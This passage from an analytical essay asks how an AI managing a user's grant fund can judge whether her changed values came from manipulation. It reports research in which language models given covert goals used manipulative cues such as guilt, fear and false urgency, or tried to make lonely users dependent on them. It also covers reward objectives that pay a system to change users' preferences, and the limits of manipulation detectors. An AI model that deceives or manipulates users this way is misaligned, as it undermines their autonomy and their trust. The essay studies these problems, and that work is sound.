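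His own test permits some such deception. If a patient would trust vaccines after reading everything, but would panic on reading one alarming report, then hiding the report moves her towards the belief she would endorse. But the test only allows the AI to move her towards her own informed opinion, so if she would still distrust vaccines after reading everything, the AI may not persuade her to trust them.

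Tarsney describes how researchers could measure whether an AI misleads people. They would record people's beliefs and choices before and after exposure to the AI and compare both with what people endorse in the best available approximation of semi-ideal conditions. They would have to repeat this with many people and many questions, which he estimates would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model. Since companies can cheaply produce many variants of a model, he concludes that people could not do this at scale and that other AI systems would have to do much of the checking.

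An easier method is to ask the AI itself. Owain Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask a truthful system whether a day of their own research would change their opinion much. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not sufficient, because people often cannot question the source of an advertisement or a political message, and a capable system could gain so much trust that users never think to ask.

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, Berger criticises the deception half of the proposal. Berger argues that a definition based only on effects misses what people mean by strategic deception, lumps simple errors together with the behaviour that could cause large-scale harm, and gives little guidance to researchers who look for deception in a model's internal workings. Berger proposes instead that a system strategically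 deceives someone only if two states produce its behaviour, one that works like a belief that a claim is false and one that works like a desire that the person believe it.

The criticism is strong if we want to predict what a system will do next. Tarsney concedes that a system that intends to deceive may do so in more circumstances than one that misleads by accident. But Ana's AI has to judge a change that has already happened, and a false belief the chatbot produced by accident is no better a basis for her values than one it produced on purpose.

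### When the value itself has changed

The test has a more serious problem with values. Suppose that, given all the information, Ana would give 80 per cent of the fund to anti-poverty work in her city under her old values and 20 per cent under her new ones. An influence that takes her from 80 to 20 moves her away from what the earlier Ana would endorse and to what the later Ana would endorse. All five routes, including her friend's patient arguments, were therefore manipulative if the earlier Ana sets the standard, and none of them was if the later Ana does.

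Studying everything about both causes might itself change what Ana cares about, so a more promising way to apply the test is for her AI to ask whether the earlier Ana would have adopted the new value in semi-ideal conditions. If she would have, it hardly matters that a one-sided chatbot led her to it first. If she would have kept her old values, the chatbot's omissions probably explain the change.

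This version would help with the chatbot and the documentary, but it has its own problems. Ana would have to read the records in some order and might end up caring most about whichever suffering she read about first, in which case there would be no single answer to what she would endorse. Some welcome values come from experiences that no records could replace, such as Paul's example of parenthood. Persuaders could also alter the records. Tarsney warns that AI systems can write huge numbers of reviews, articles and essays, which would become part of the information that defines semi-ideal conditions.

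### A model of changing values

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of the choice between earlier and later values. In the usual model of a decision-making AI, called a Markov decision process, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores that step. Their version has a reward function for each state of mind the person could be in, and the system's actions can change the person's state of mind. Each function can score any step, including steps taken while the person is in a different state of mind. A man who hates conspiracy theories can therefore say how bad it would be to see them after he had come to love them.

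Bob is that man. If the system scores each step by his values at the time, the first exposure scores minus 100 and each later one plus 100. The total is zero over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten. Over three or more steps, the system earns more this way than by leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and no way back to the first. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after changing the person than it ever could without doing so, the best strategy over a long enough period is to change the person.

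Changing the scores to reflect how terrible Bob finds conversion wouldn't settle whether it is worthwhile. If he scored it at minus 10,000, the converted Bob could raise his own scores to make conversion worthwhile again, and the two could go on like this indefinitely. Adding the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute.

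An alternative is to score everything by the values the person had at the start. If Bob began using the system before his conversion, it would never show him conspiracy theories, which seems right. But if he began afterwards, it would show him nothing else, and if he lost interest, it would convert him again, because it would still be scoring by the values he had when he began. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his values again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because the system's influence would keep him giving the same answer. Similarly, an AI that started working for Ana a month after she joined the group would protect the group's values against her friend's arguments.

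Serving a person's initial values can also change him in ways he later judges to be for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate living as a poet. An AI that evaluated every outcome by Derek's original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

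### The same numbers, two stories

In Bob's case, an influence he doesn't want leads him to want it, but that alone doesn't justify a rule protecting him from conversion. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised and feels energetic, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and would rather be left alone.

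Diana's case has exactly the same states, actions, probabilities and scores as Bob's, but many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. Any rule that uses only this mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one wrong. Not everyone shares these reactions, and Carroll and colleagues admit that nudging Diana may be paternalistic. But the argument requires only one pair of cases that have the same structure and deserve different verdicts.

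A defender of formal rules could answer that a fuller model would include whatever distinguishes Bob from Diana. That is probably true, but the legitimacy of a change would then depend on which facts somebody adds to the model, and the mathematics cannot determine which facts should be added. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a system could obtain all the relevant facts from people as scores.

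They went on to compare eight objectives that a designer might give an AI whose actions can change what people want.

| Objective | What the AI tries to maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The score of each step by the person's values at the time | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The score of every step by the values she ends up with | Any influence is acceptable if the changed person approves |
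| Initial reward | The score of every step by her original values | Her values get locked in, and she may end up miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The score of each step by the values she would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help her improve on those values, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided that her values develop as they would have without the AI | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
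| Myopic reward | The score of the next step only | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, remains attractive |
| Privileged reward | The score of every step by one set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the correct values |
| ParetoUD | Outcomes that no possible version of her considers worse than if the AI had done nothing | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

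Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) to permit influence only when every version of the person would welcome it. No influence meets that standard in Bob's case, so the AI does nothing. That seems right for Bob, but the standard doesn't help Ana, because her earlier self would object if the AI moved the money and her later self objects if it doesn't.

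The result covers eight proposals and a handful of simple examples, and the comparison relies on judgments about which influences are undesirable, so it does not prove that no good objective exists. Still, the AI in the model already knows all of a person's possible values and how they change, so better data alone would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count.

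*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) mentions a compromise from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. Ana's AI might divide the money between the two causes on this basis. But if the group manipulated her, the compromise would give the group's work a share of the fund. To prevent that, the AI would have to give manipulated values less weight, so it would again need a test to identify them.

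### Ammann's test of self-direction

Nora Ammann suggests that a value change is legitimate to the degree that the person undergoing it directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it along the way. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution came to power or makes decisions rather than whether its decisions are good. Her example is three people who all come to love jazz, so the merits of the new value cannot explain any difference in legitimacy between them.

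Daniel once fell asleep from boredom at a jazz concert, but he suspects that jazz has a value he hasn't yet grasped. He spends weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, though he could give up at any point. At first he struggles to pay attention, but he gradually comes to love the music. In Callard's terms, he acts on a proleptic reason.

Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love the music. She may have gone to the first few meetings freely, but the cult's methods soon took away her control over what happened next.

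Finley had no view of jazz until a recommender system began to show them videos about its joys. Within weeks Finley was obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it. Unlike Daniel, Finley had no earlier sense that jazz might be worth pursuing, and the system served a company's financial interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing. But nobody overpowered Finley as the cult overpowered Elsa. Ammann therefore considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

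The test gives plausible verdicts on three of Ana's routes. She could have ended the conversations with her friend whenever she liked, whereas the group made it steadily harder to leave. Her video feed resembles Finley's. The other two verdicts are more doubtful. She could not put the documentary out of her mind, so she had little control over its effect, even if the film was honest and deserved her attention. She had plenty of control over her conversations with the chatbot, since she asked the questions and could have closed the window at any time, but it still misled her.

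It is also hard to tell whether someone could have stopped. A committed member of the group and a committed jazz student may both never try to leave, because they don't want to. To tell them apart, Ana's AI would have to know what would have happened if they had tried. Early evidence would be the most useful, such as how the group responded the first time the member missed a meeting.

### Self-binding and unforeseen effects

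Some sensible changes require a person to give up the power to stop. If stopping halfway across a hanging bridge is dangerous, someone who wants to reach the other side may reasonably commit herself to walking all the way. People who enter a strict treatment programme for addiction may have similar reasons for wanting the staff to ignore their later pleas to stop. If both the person who starts and the better-informed person she becomes approve of the change, it seems odd to call it illegitimate just because she could not turn back.

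Ammann takes this objection seriously but is wary of relying on what a better-informed self would approve. There may be no single such self, and nobody knows in practice what it would approve. She accepts that her test will sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful without giving people some way to opt out. She thinks the requirement is still worth keeping, because giving it up could lead to far worse outcomes.

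Self-directed change can also lead to terrible values. Suppose a man as peaceful as Gandhi can earn a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him one per cent more like a murderer. After the first pill, he minds the second slightly less. He chooses each pill freely and could stop after any of them, so every step passes Ammann's test, yet his original self would be horrified by the person he becomes. He could protect himself with a legal agreement limiting how many pills he may take. But his later self will want to break the agreement, and if the AI enforces it, the AI sides with his earlier self against someone who directed his own changes. Alice's assistant faces the same difficulty when she tells it to forget her diet.

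Another problem is that people may choose a process without knowing what it will do to them. A patient might freely take an antidepressant that helps most people, only for it to cause a psychosis that changes what he cares about, and he would hardly have directed that change. Requiring people to foresee the result would rule out this case, but it would also rule out Daniel, who could not know what loving jazz would be like, and nearly everyone who has had a child.

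Ammann's second condition offers a better answer. Daniel could notice how he was changing and reconsider after each concert, while the patient had no such chance once the drug had taken effect. On this view, whether a person could learn as she went and still turn back matters more than how much she knew at the start. But many ordinary changes would score poorly, because people pick up the values of a new workplace or circle of friends without deciding to. Ammann allows for degrees of legitimacy and presents her account as a starting point that she hopes to test against parenting and education. Ana's AI would still have to decide how much self-direction is enough.

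### Limits on how far an AI may change people

*Constructive Alignment*, which Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran presented at a workshop in January 2026, takes a different approach. It asks how a designer should restrict an AI's own influence on what people want. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always satisfies it, and they think that AI systems which interact with people cannot avoid changing them. They propose five limits:

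- Inner coherence: the AI must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went when she looks back from the end of the period.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must stay close to where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
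- Epistemic integrity: the AI must not be expected to increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final reward in Carroll and colleagues' comparison. A person whom a group has thoroughly converted will look back with approval, so the most effective manipulation passes the test most easily. The limit on factual errors protects her better. The chatbot with its ten one-sided facts would violate this limit without lying. But the limit excludes moral disagreements by design, so a change in values that involved no factual mistake would not violate it.

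Bounded influence limits how far Ana's preferences may be from the baseline at any time, and it also limits the sum of those distances over the whole period. Suppose the first limit is 5 points and the second is 30, with distances added up monthly. A chatbot that permanently raises the weight Ana gives the new cause by 3 points exceeds the second limit in the eleventh month. One that raises it by 5 points for three months, after which the effect wears off, reaches only half of that limit. So the rule can prohibit a small lasting change and allow a larger temporary one, even though the lasting change may be the one she has thought about and kept.

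*Constructive Alignment* does not settle the sizes of these limits, the baseline or the methods of measurement, and it says that other limits might be equally reasonable. It also says that staying close to a baseline is the wrong aim when a person's preferences were already developing harmfully, as in addiction. These rules govern an AI's own conduct, so they would help a designer decide what Ana's chatbot may do to her, but her grants AI has to respond to changes that other people and systems have already caused.

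Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, study what happens when an assistant sticks too closely to someone's past values. In their model, each person's values move towards those that best suit current social conditions, and also towards her assistant's picture of her. That picture is always slightly out of date. If social conditions drift steadily, the person's values trail behind them by

(1 / *w*) × (1 + *a* / *l*) steps,

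where *w* is how quickly she learns from her surroundings, *a* is how strongly the assistant influences her, and *l* is how quickly it updates its picture. With *w* at 0.05, a person without an assistant trails by 20 steps. With the default settings of 0.1 for both *a* and *l*, she trails by 40. If the assistant updates five times faster, the lag falls to 24.

The researchers also simulated 1,000 pairs of people and assistants. After a sudden social change, people strongly influenced by their assistants took much longer to adapt, and after an extreme change they could remain stuck. They kept using their assistants because each assistant still agreed with its user, even though neither matched the changed world. The researchers built the assistant's backward pull into the model, so these results illustrate a mechanism and are not evidence about real users.

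The model also assumes that some set of values best suits the times and that people do better by moving towards it. As with Bob and Diana, the same equations would apply equally well if a demagogue were changing what society rewards and assistants were helping their users hold out against him. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral duty. Faster updating would stop Ana's AI from holding her to values she had outgrown, but it would also make the AI adopt the group's values sooner.

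## Detecting manipulation from the evidence an AI has

An AI that could recognise manipulation would know when to adopt a person's new values quickly and when to wait. But every account of manipulation fails to cover some clear cases, and some philosophers conclude that the concept has no exact definition. If they are right, an AI can only weigh the signs of manipulation, as a doctor does with an illness that has no single defining symptom.

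### Manipulation without a definition

The philosopher Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she associated it with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct, appeals to non-rational impulses and interference with rational deliberation, but held that none of these features is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative. For example, Iago is shrewd and deceives Othello without putting much open pressure on him, while a nagging teenager applies pressure with no deception and little shrewdness.

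Cohen develops a fuller version of this view in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025). He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble each other as members of a family do. The more of the relevant features an influence has, the closer it is to a standard example. He lists ten:

- what kind of influence the influencer intends
- how strongly he intends it
- whether he gets into the other person's head
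- whether he exploits a psychological vulnerability
- whether he bypasses or subverts her rational control
- whether he hides what he is doing
- how the influence affects her
- whether he acts for his own sake
- whether he makes her a pawn in a larger plan
- how little influence people would normally expect in that situation

Cohen thinks that when people see enough of these features together, they perceive manipulation, with one person operating another like a machine. Ana's group fits that description better than her friend does, since its members played on her liking for praise and made it hard for her to think critically. But four of the ten features concern the influencer's aims, which Ana's AI can rarely observe.

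Other writers, such as Anne Barnhill, leave open whether a definition exists and argue that people can manage without one. In her chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk, she says that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying which feature of an influence made people call it manipulative, and then asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable.

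Cass Sunstein also doubts that one definition will cover everything. In *Manipulation* (2025), he describes a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" without mentioning $90 in mandatory fees, and a father who presses his adult child to visit by remarking that he may not live much longer. Sunstein proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and argues that an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose. A regulator could ban the hotel's practice without deciding whether the father is manipulative. Ana's AI cannot limit itself to the easy cases in this way, because it has to respond somehow once she asks it to move the money.

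### What a score loses

An AI that weighs signs of manipulation will tend to produce a score. A score can reflect many small pieces of evidence, and it leaves room for influences that are neither clearly manipulative nor clearly innocent. But it can also make the reason for a verdict hard to see.

Suppose an AI gives one point for each of Cohen's features. If Ana's friend had secretly taken money to win her over, he might score four, for intending to change her, hiding his purpose, acting for his own sake and making her part of a larger plan. A group of sincere believers who were open about their aims might also score four, for exploiting her loneliness, weakening her judgment, leaving her isolated and influencing her far more than one would expect from new acquaintances. But the AI has more reason to doubt a value Ana got from the group, because she could test the friend's arguments for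 herself.

Giving some features more weight would separate the two cases, but someone would have to choose the weights. Those who define manipulation as hidden influence would give the most weight to concealment, while those who think it damages reasoning would give the most to the effect on Ana's judgment. They would still disagree about what manipulation is, but the disagreement would be harder to notice because it would be about weights. If the AI used Ackerman's list, it would also have to score unethical conduct, so its moral opinions would affect the result.

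The AI must also choose a cut-off score to decide whether to follow Ana's instruction. It could then treat two people with almost identical histories differently. A skilled persuader who knew the cut-off could stay just below it. Ana could dispute the claim that her new friends lied to her, but she would have little way to challenge a score of 0.63.

A high score might not show that anything was wrong. Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that no feature that would make an influence wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. Barnhill's approach suits Ana's AI better. The AI would record each troubling fact separately and assess how far the new value depends on it, without adding the facts together.

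### Google DeepMind's experiments

The largest attempt to count signs of manipulation in conversations with an AI is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026. The researchers used the language model Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with a total of 10,101 people. They ran one experiment for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India).

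Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they said how strongly they supported a measure such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Some talked to a model that was told to pursue a covert goal with manipulative cues. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest read cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

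The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around someone, casting doubt on her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. In the policy conversations, at least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8 per cent of replies from the model that had only a covert goal.

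The extra cues made little difference. The table shows the percentage of participants who changed their opinion in the direction the model or the cards favoured. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on that side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Switched" covers people who began on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model with only a covert goal | Cards |
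|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 56 | 55 | 47 |
| Policy: switched | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| Finance: strengthened | 49 | 42 | 17 |
| Finance: switched | 65 | 62 | 35 |
| Health: strengthened | 59 | 50 | 58 |
| Health: switched | 55 | 41 | 46 |

On policy, both models changed more opinions than the cards did. The two models did not differ significantly from each other, even though one used cues more than three times as often. With the instruction to manipulate, the model did strengthen more opinions about the funds and persuade more people to switch supplements. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they could not tell whether cues explained those differences.

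People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The appeals to fear or guilt may have put people off, but the model may also have used them because people were already resisting.

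The experiments have a more basic limitation for Ana's AI: their outcome measure can't separate manipulation from persuasion. It counts everyone whose opinion shifted, whether a sound argument convinced them or the model frightened them. The researchers acknowledge this by calling the measure "persuasive efficacy". They also suggest that the models did well in finance partly because a conversation let people explore technical details that the cards did not. Studies of political persuasion have also found that factual claims account for much of the effect. So the similar policy results don't show that manipulation has no effect. The two models could have changed the same number of minds by different means, and some of the resulting opinions could deserve less weight than others.

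Participants noticed little of the manipulation. On a five-point scale, those who discussed policy with the model instructed to manipulate rated its helpfulness at 4.24 and its balance at 3.50, compared with 4.25 and 3.70 for the other model. If Ana's AI asked her whether a chatbot had been helpful and fair, it could infer very little from her answer about the chatbot's instructions.

Results from one country also did not reliably predict results in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to act on their opinions, even though fewer of them had strengthened those opinions. A detector that works well on British conversations might therefore be less accurate on Indian ones.

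### How well judges recognise the cues

In these experiments, another language model judged which replies contained cues. The researchers tested it in several ways. On clear examples that at least two outside experts had labelled, it was right 94.8 per cent of the time. It caught 93.8 per cent of the cues, and 92.8 per cent of the replies it flagged contained one.

The judge did much worse on harder examples. For each cue, the researchers collected up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and asked two people to label each reply. The newer judge matched their labels only 57.3 per cent of the time, and 69.9 per cent of its flags were correct. The test was deliberately difficult, with many borderline cases and no obviously innocent replies, but borderline cases are also where Ana's AI would most need help.

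It is also unclear whose labels the judge should match. Experts reviewed a small sample of the difficult replies, and their agreement with the judge was only 0.15, where 1 would be perfect. Their agreement with the ordinary raters was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. The researchers think this suggests the judge had learned a more stable idea of the cues than the ordinary raters had. They may be right, but 0.15 is very weak agreement, and the sample was small. Smith and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their chatbot, even though they knew it was manipulative.

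If people recognise manipulation by perceiving it, as Cohen holds, one would expect them to agree more often than these raters did. Cohen could reply that the raters were looking for particular cues in single replies, whereas manipulation is visible only in a whole relationship. A remark that seems harmless on its own might be the tenth attempt that week to make someone feel guilty. This is a fair reply, but it means a detector needs much more context than a single message.

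Reading more messages also produces more false alarms. The DeepMind researchers generated conversations in which a model merely helped a simulated user reach a decision, and the judge found cues in 1.9 per cent of the replies. If it flagged the messages of Ana's friend at that rate, it would find cues in nine or ten of 500 messages. Listed together, they could make a patient and honest man look like a manipulator. An AI that reads a long correspondence should therefore compare the rate of cues with the normal rate between friends, not just count them.

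A test with simulated users may also fail to predict what a model will do to Ana, because how often a model uses cues depends partly on how the other person behaves. The model instructed to manipulate used cues in 64.5 per cent of its replies to simulated users, more than double its rate with real people.

### Detecting manipulation and predicting its effect

Even a perfect detector of manipulative cues would not show whether those cues changed anyone's mind. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) directly compares detecting cues with measuring belief change. It notes that researchers have mostly built tests of manipulation detection from material such as film dialogue, reality television, courtroom transcripts and conversations written by language models. Few of these tests measure how the target's beliefs changed.

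For their own dataset, PUPPET, they asked 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to seek advice from GPT-4o on an everyday matter, such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In most conditions, the model had a hidden aim. Some aims were harmful, such as making a lonely person depend on the chatbot, and others were meant to benefit the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that AI can provide emotional support.

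Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to all the conversations. Of the nine measures these methods produced, only a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved. The correlation was 0.137, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. The researchers do not conclude that the detectors fail at their own task. A conversation can contain plenty of manipulative language without changing the listener's beliefs, and subtle steering can change them considerably without setting off a detector.

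They also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and the predictions were off by an average of 14 to 17 points out of 100. Adding details of each person's background and personality made little difference. As in the experiment by Teng and colleagues, extreme ratings may have drifted towards the middle regardless of the conversation, and the models could have predicted some of that drift from the initial ratings alone.

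Predicting a large change of mind also does not show that anything is wrong with it, because an excellent argument should change someone's mind. Ana's AI needs to know both that an influence had a particular fault and that this fault helped to produce her new value. PUPPET shows that evidence of a fault reveals little about its effect. But it measured beliefs immediately after one conversation, so it cannot show whether manipulative language better predicts changes in values over months.

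### Changes that nobody brought about

Sometimes a person's values appear to change although nobody has influenced them. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people sometimes answered a repeated question differently although nobody had tried to persuade them. An AI that treated every changed answer as a sign of influence would raise many false alarms. Suppose it asked Ana ten moral questions and repeated them a week later, and each answer had an independent 10 per cent chance of differing. The probability of at least one change would be about 65 per cent.

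People who considered more features of the patients changed their answers more often, and so did those who took longer to decide. These results suggest that unstable answers are not necessarily careless. Someone who takes more considerations seriously may find more choices close, and so may answer them differently on different days.

Keswani and colleagues also built a statistical model of each person's choices in each session. For 153 of the 404 people studied, both their answers and the factors that seemed to guide them were unstable. Models trained on these people's earlier answers usually became worse at predicting later ones. If Ana's AI can no longer predict her choices, she may have met a manipulator, or she may be one of the many people whose choices are hard to predict.

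Even a steady trend can be ambiguous. The participants who came to weigh fewer factors might have been tired, or they might have worked out what mattered most to them, and either could produce the same sequence of choices. Waiting helps distinguish a real change from a passing fluctuation, because a real change usually lasts. But it does not show whether the change is legitimate, because values produced by manipulation can last too.

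### How many alarms would be false

A detector's usefulness depends on how common illegitimate value changes are, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of value changes are illegitimate, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the legitimate ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 20 are illegitimate, and the detector catches 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 legitimate changes. Of its 114 flags, 16 are correct, or about 14 per cent.

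If an AI refused to follow any value that such a detector flagged, it would override about six people with legitimate new values for each person it protected. The detector would be more useful for reassurance that a change is legitimate, since only 4 of the 886 changes it did not flag would be illegitimate.

This detector flags illegitimate changes eight times as often as legitimate ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a change is illegitimate by eight. The odds start at 2 to 98 and rise to 16 to 98, a probability of about 14 per cent. The probability after a flag would be much higher if the AI already had other grounds for concern. Suppose that 30 per cent of value changes are illegitimate among people who have recently joined a group and lost touch with their old friends. A flag would then raise the probability to about 77 per cent.

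If a second detector with the same accuracy also flagged the change, the two flags together would raise the original 2 per cent to about 57 per cent, provided the detectors' errors were independent. Two language models trained on similar material would probably make many of the same mistakes. If the second just repeated the first one's errors, its agreement would add no evidence. Checking a factual claim the group made, or asking one of Ana's old friends what happened, would be more likely to provide independent evidence.

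Nobody has measured the real base rate. In the closest large study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand conversations with Claude, with higher rates in personal areas such as relationships. That figure suggests the problem is rare in ordinary use of one assistant, but it isn't the number Ana's AI needs, because it counts conversations, most of which change nobody's values, and describes potential harm rather than actual changes. It also leaves out other influences, such as families, preachers and video feeds.

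The base rate also depends on what counts as manipulation. Cohen includes ordinary acts such as setting an alarm clock ten minutes fast to fool oneself, exaggerating the reason for being late, and giving a grouchy landlord a cheerful smile. On this broad view, almost every value has some manipulation in its history, so a detector that correctly found it would be useless. If only brainwashing counts, the base rate is close to zero.

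This uncertainty also affects the accuracy figures. To learn that a detector catches 80 per cent of illegitimate changes, researchers would need a set of real changes and a reliable way to tell which were illegitimate. Experimenters can control who talks to a manipulative chatbot, but they cannot ethically manipulate people into new lifelong values. They would have to rely on someone's judgment of people's histories, and different accounts of manipulation lead to different judgments.

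### Several causes, some of them out of sight

Values rarely change for a single reason. Ana might have joined the group, watched the documentary and talked to her friend in the same year. If all three moved her towards the same cause, her AI would have to work out how much the group contributed, and whether she would have changed without it.

Even a good experiment can answer that question only for groups of people. In DeepMind's finance experiments, about 65 of every 100 people who started on the other side switched funds after talking to the model with instructions to manipulate, compared with 35 after reading the cards. Because the researchers assigned people at random, we can infer that at least 30 of those 65 switched because they talked to the model instead of reading the cards, but nobody can tell which ones. The others might have switched in either condition. Asking them wouldn't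 settle it, because people often don't know why they changed their minds. Ana's case is harder still, because there is no comparison group to indicate what would have happened if she had never met these people.

Her AI will also have much more evidence of some influences than of others. It may have a complete transcript of her conversations with the chatbot, a list of the videos she watched and a copy of the documentary. The friend and the group leave the least evidence, yet they are the two clear cases that any usable test has to get right. An AI that looked for the cause only in its records would tend to blame the best-documented influences, and might attribute a change to a video feed when it began in a face-to-face conversation.

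Gaps in the record are ambiguous as well. A group that wants to avoid scrutiny may tell its members not to bring their phones, but so may a religious retreat or a family that dislikes phones at dinner. The AI could fill some of the gaps by recording more of Ana's life, but this would greatly reduce her privacy and that of everyone she meets. The AI would also have to allow for people who know it is watching. A manipulator could keep his messages polite and save the pressure for private meetings. Someone who wanted the AI to distrust a sincere change could send Ana crudely manipulative messages in favour of her new cause.

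Ana can fill some of the gaps herself. She may be wrong about why her values changed, but she can probably remember what happened when she first missed a meeting, who told her that her friends were mocking her, and whether anyone ever argued the other side. Her AI can compare those answers with her messages and what other people remember.

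## What an AI may do with a finding of manipulation

Suppose Ana's AI has compared her answers with her messages and is fairly sure that the group manipulated her. It still doesn't know whether to move the money. Accounts of manipulation classify acts of influence, but the AI has to decide about a value. It could connect the two with this argument:

1. The group manipulated Ana into caring more about the new cause.
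2. A value that manipulation produced should not guide the AI.
3. So Ana's new value should not guide the AI.

The accounts of manipulation support only the first premise. The second fails in some ordinary cases, though it sounds obvious enough to assume without argument.

### Three tests of the missing premise

Suppose the group won Ana over by flattery, but she left it after a year. Since then she has visited the new cause's projects, read its critics and talked to her old friends, and she still cares about the cause as much as before. Manipulation started her concern but doesn't explain why it has lasted. The AI would serve her badly if it discounted a value she had examined so thoroughly. The premise should therefore cover only values that manipulation still sustains. Even then it is hard to apply, because people easily find reasons for what they already believe. Reasons that Ana found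 after leaving, in places where she might have found reasons against the cause, are better evidence than reasons the group gave her.

Tonya's resolve to stay away from her abusive partner raises a different problem. Irving's manipulation produced it in one sense, since she would have gone back otherwise, but it was also her own free decision, and an AI acting for her should respect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Irving may have undermined her autonomy briefly while supporting it overall. Something similar could happen to Ana. If her friend's arguments had already convinced her, and a member of the group then flattered her out of a last-minute loss of nerve, the flattery would be a poor reason to keep the money where it was. But if her hesitation was a sensible second thought, the flattery prevented a legitimate change of mind. An AI would find it hard to tell which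 had happened.

Values instilled in childhood are the hardest test of the premise. Ana may care about poverty in her city because her mother took her to a soup kitchen when she was six, praised her for helping and made her ashamed of complaining about her own dinner. At that age she couldn't assess any of this. If the premise had no exceptions, the AI would have to discount her old value along with the new one. It might also have to discount her honesty and her sense of fairness, leaving her with few values to judge anything by. Manipulation can even improve a person's judgment, as in the encyclopedia's example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that makes her better at critical self-reflection.

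Everyone needs some values before they can assess any, which is a reason to exempt childhood from the test. But a blanket exemption would also cover parents who teach a girl that her own wishes don't matter. She has a grievance that Ana doesn't have about the soup kitchen, because Ana's upbringing left her able to question what she had learned.

### History or present endorsement

Philosophers of autonomy and free will disagree about whether a value's history matters at all. Harry Frankfurt held that it doesn't. In a 1971 paper he distinguished wanting something from wanting to have that want. As Todd explains the view, Jones robs a store freely if he wants to rob it and wants to be the sort of person who robs stores. Ana wants to fund the new cause and is glad that she does, so her value would pass Frankfurt's test however she came to hold it.

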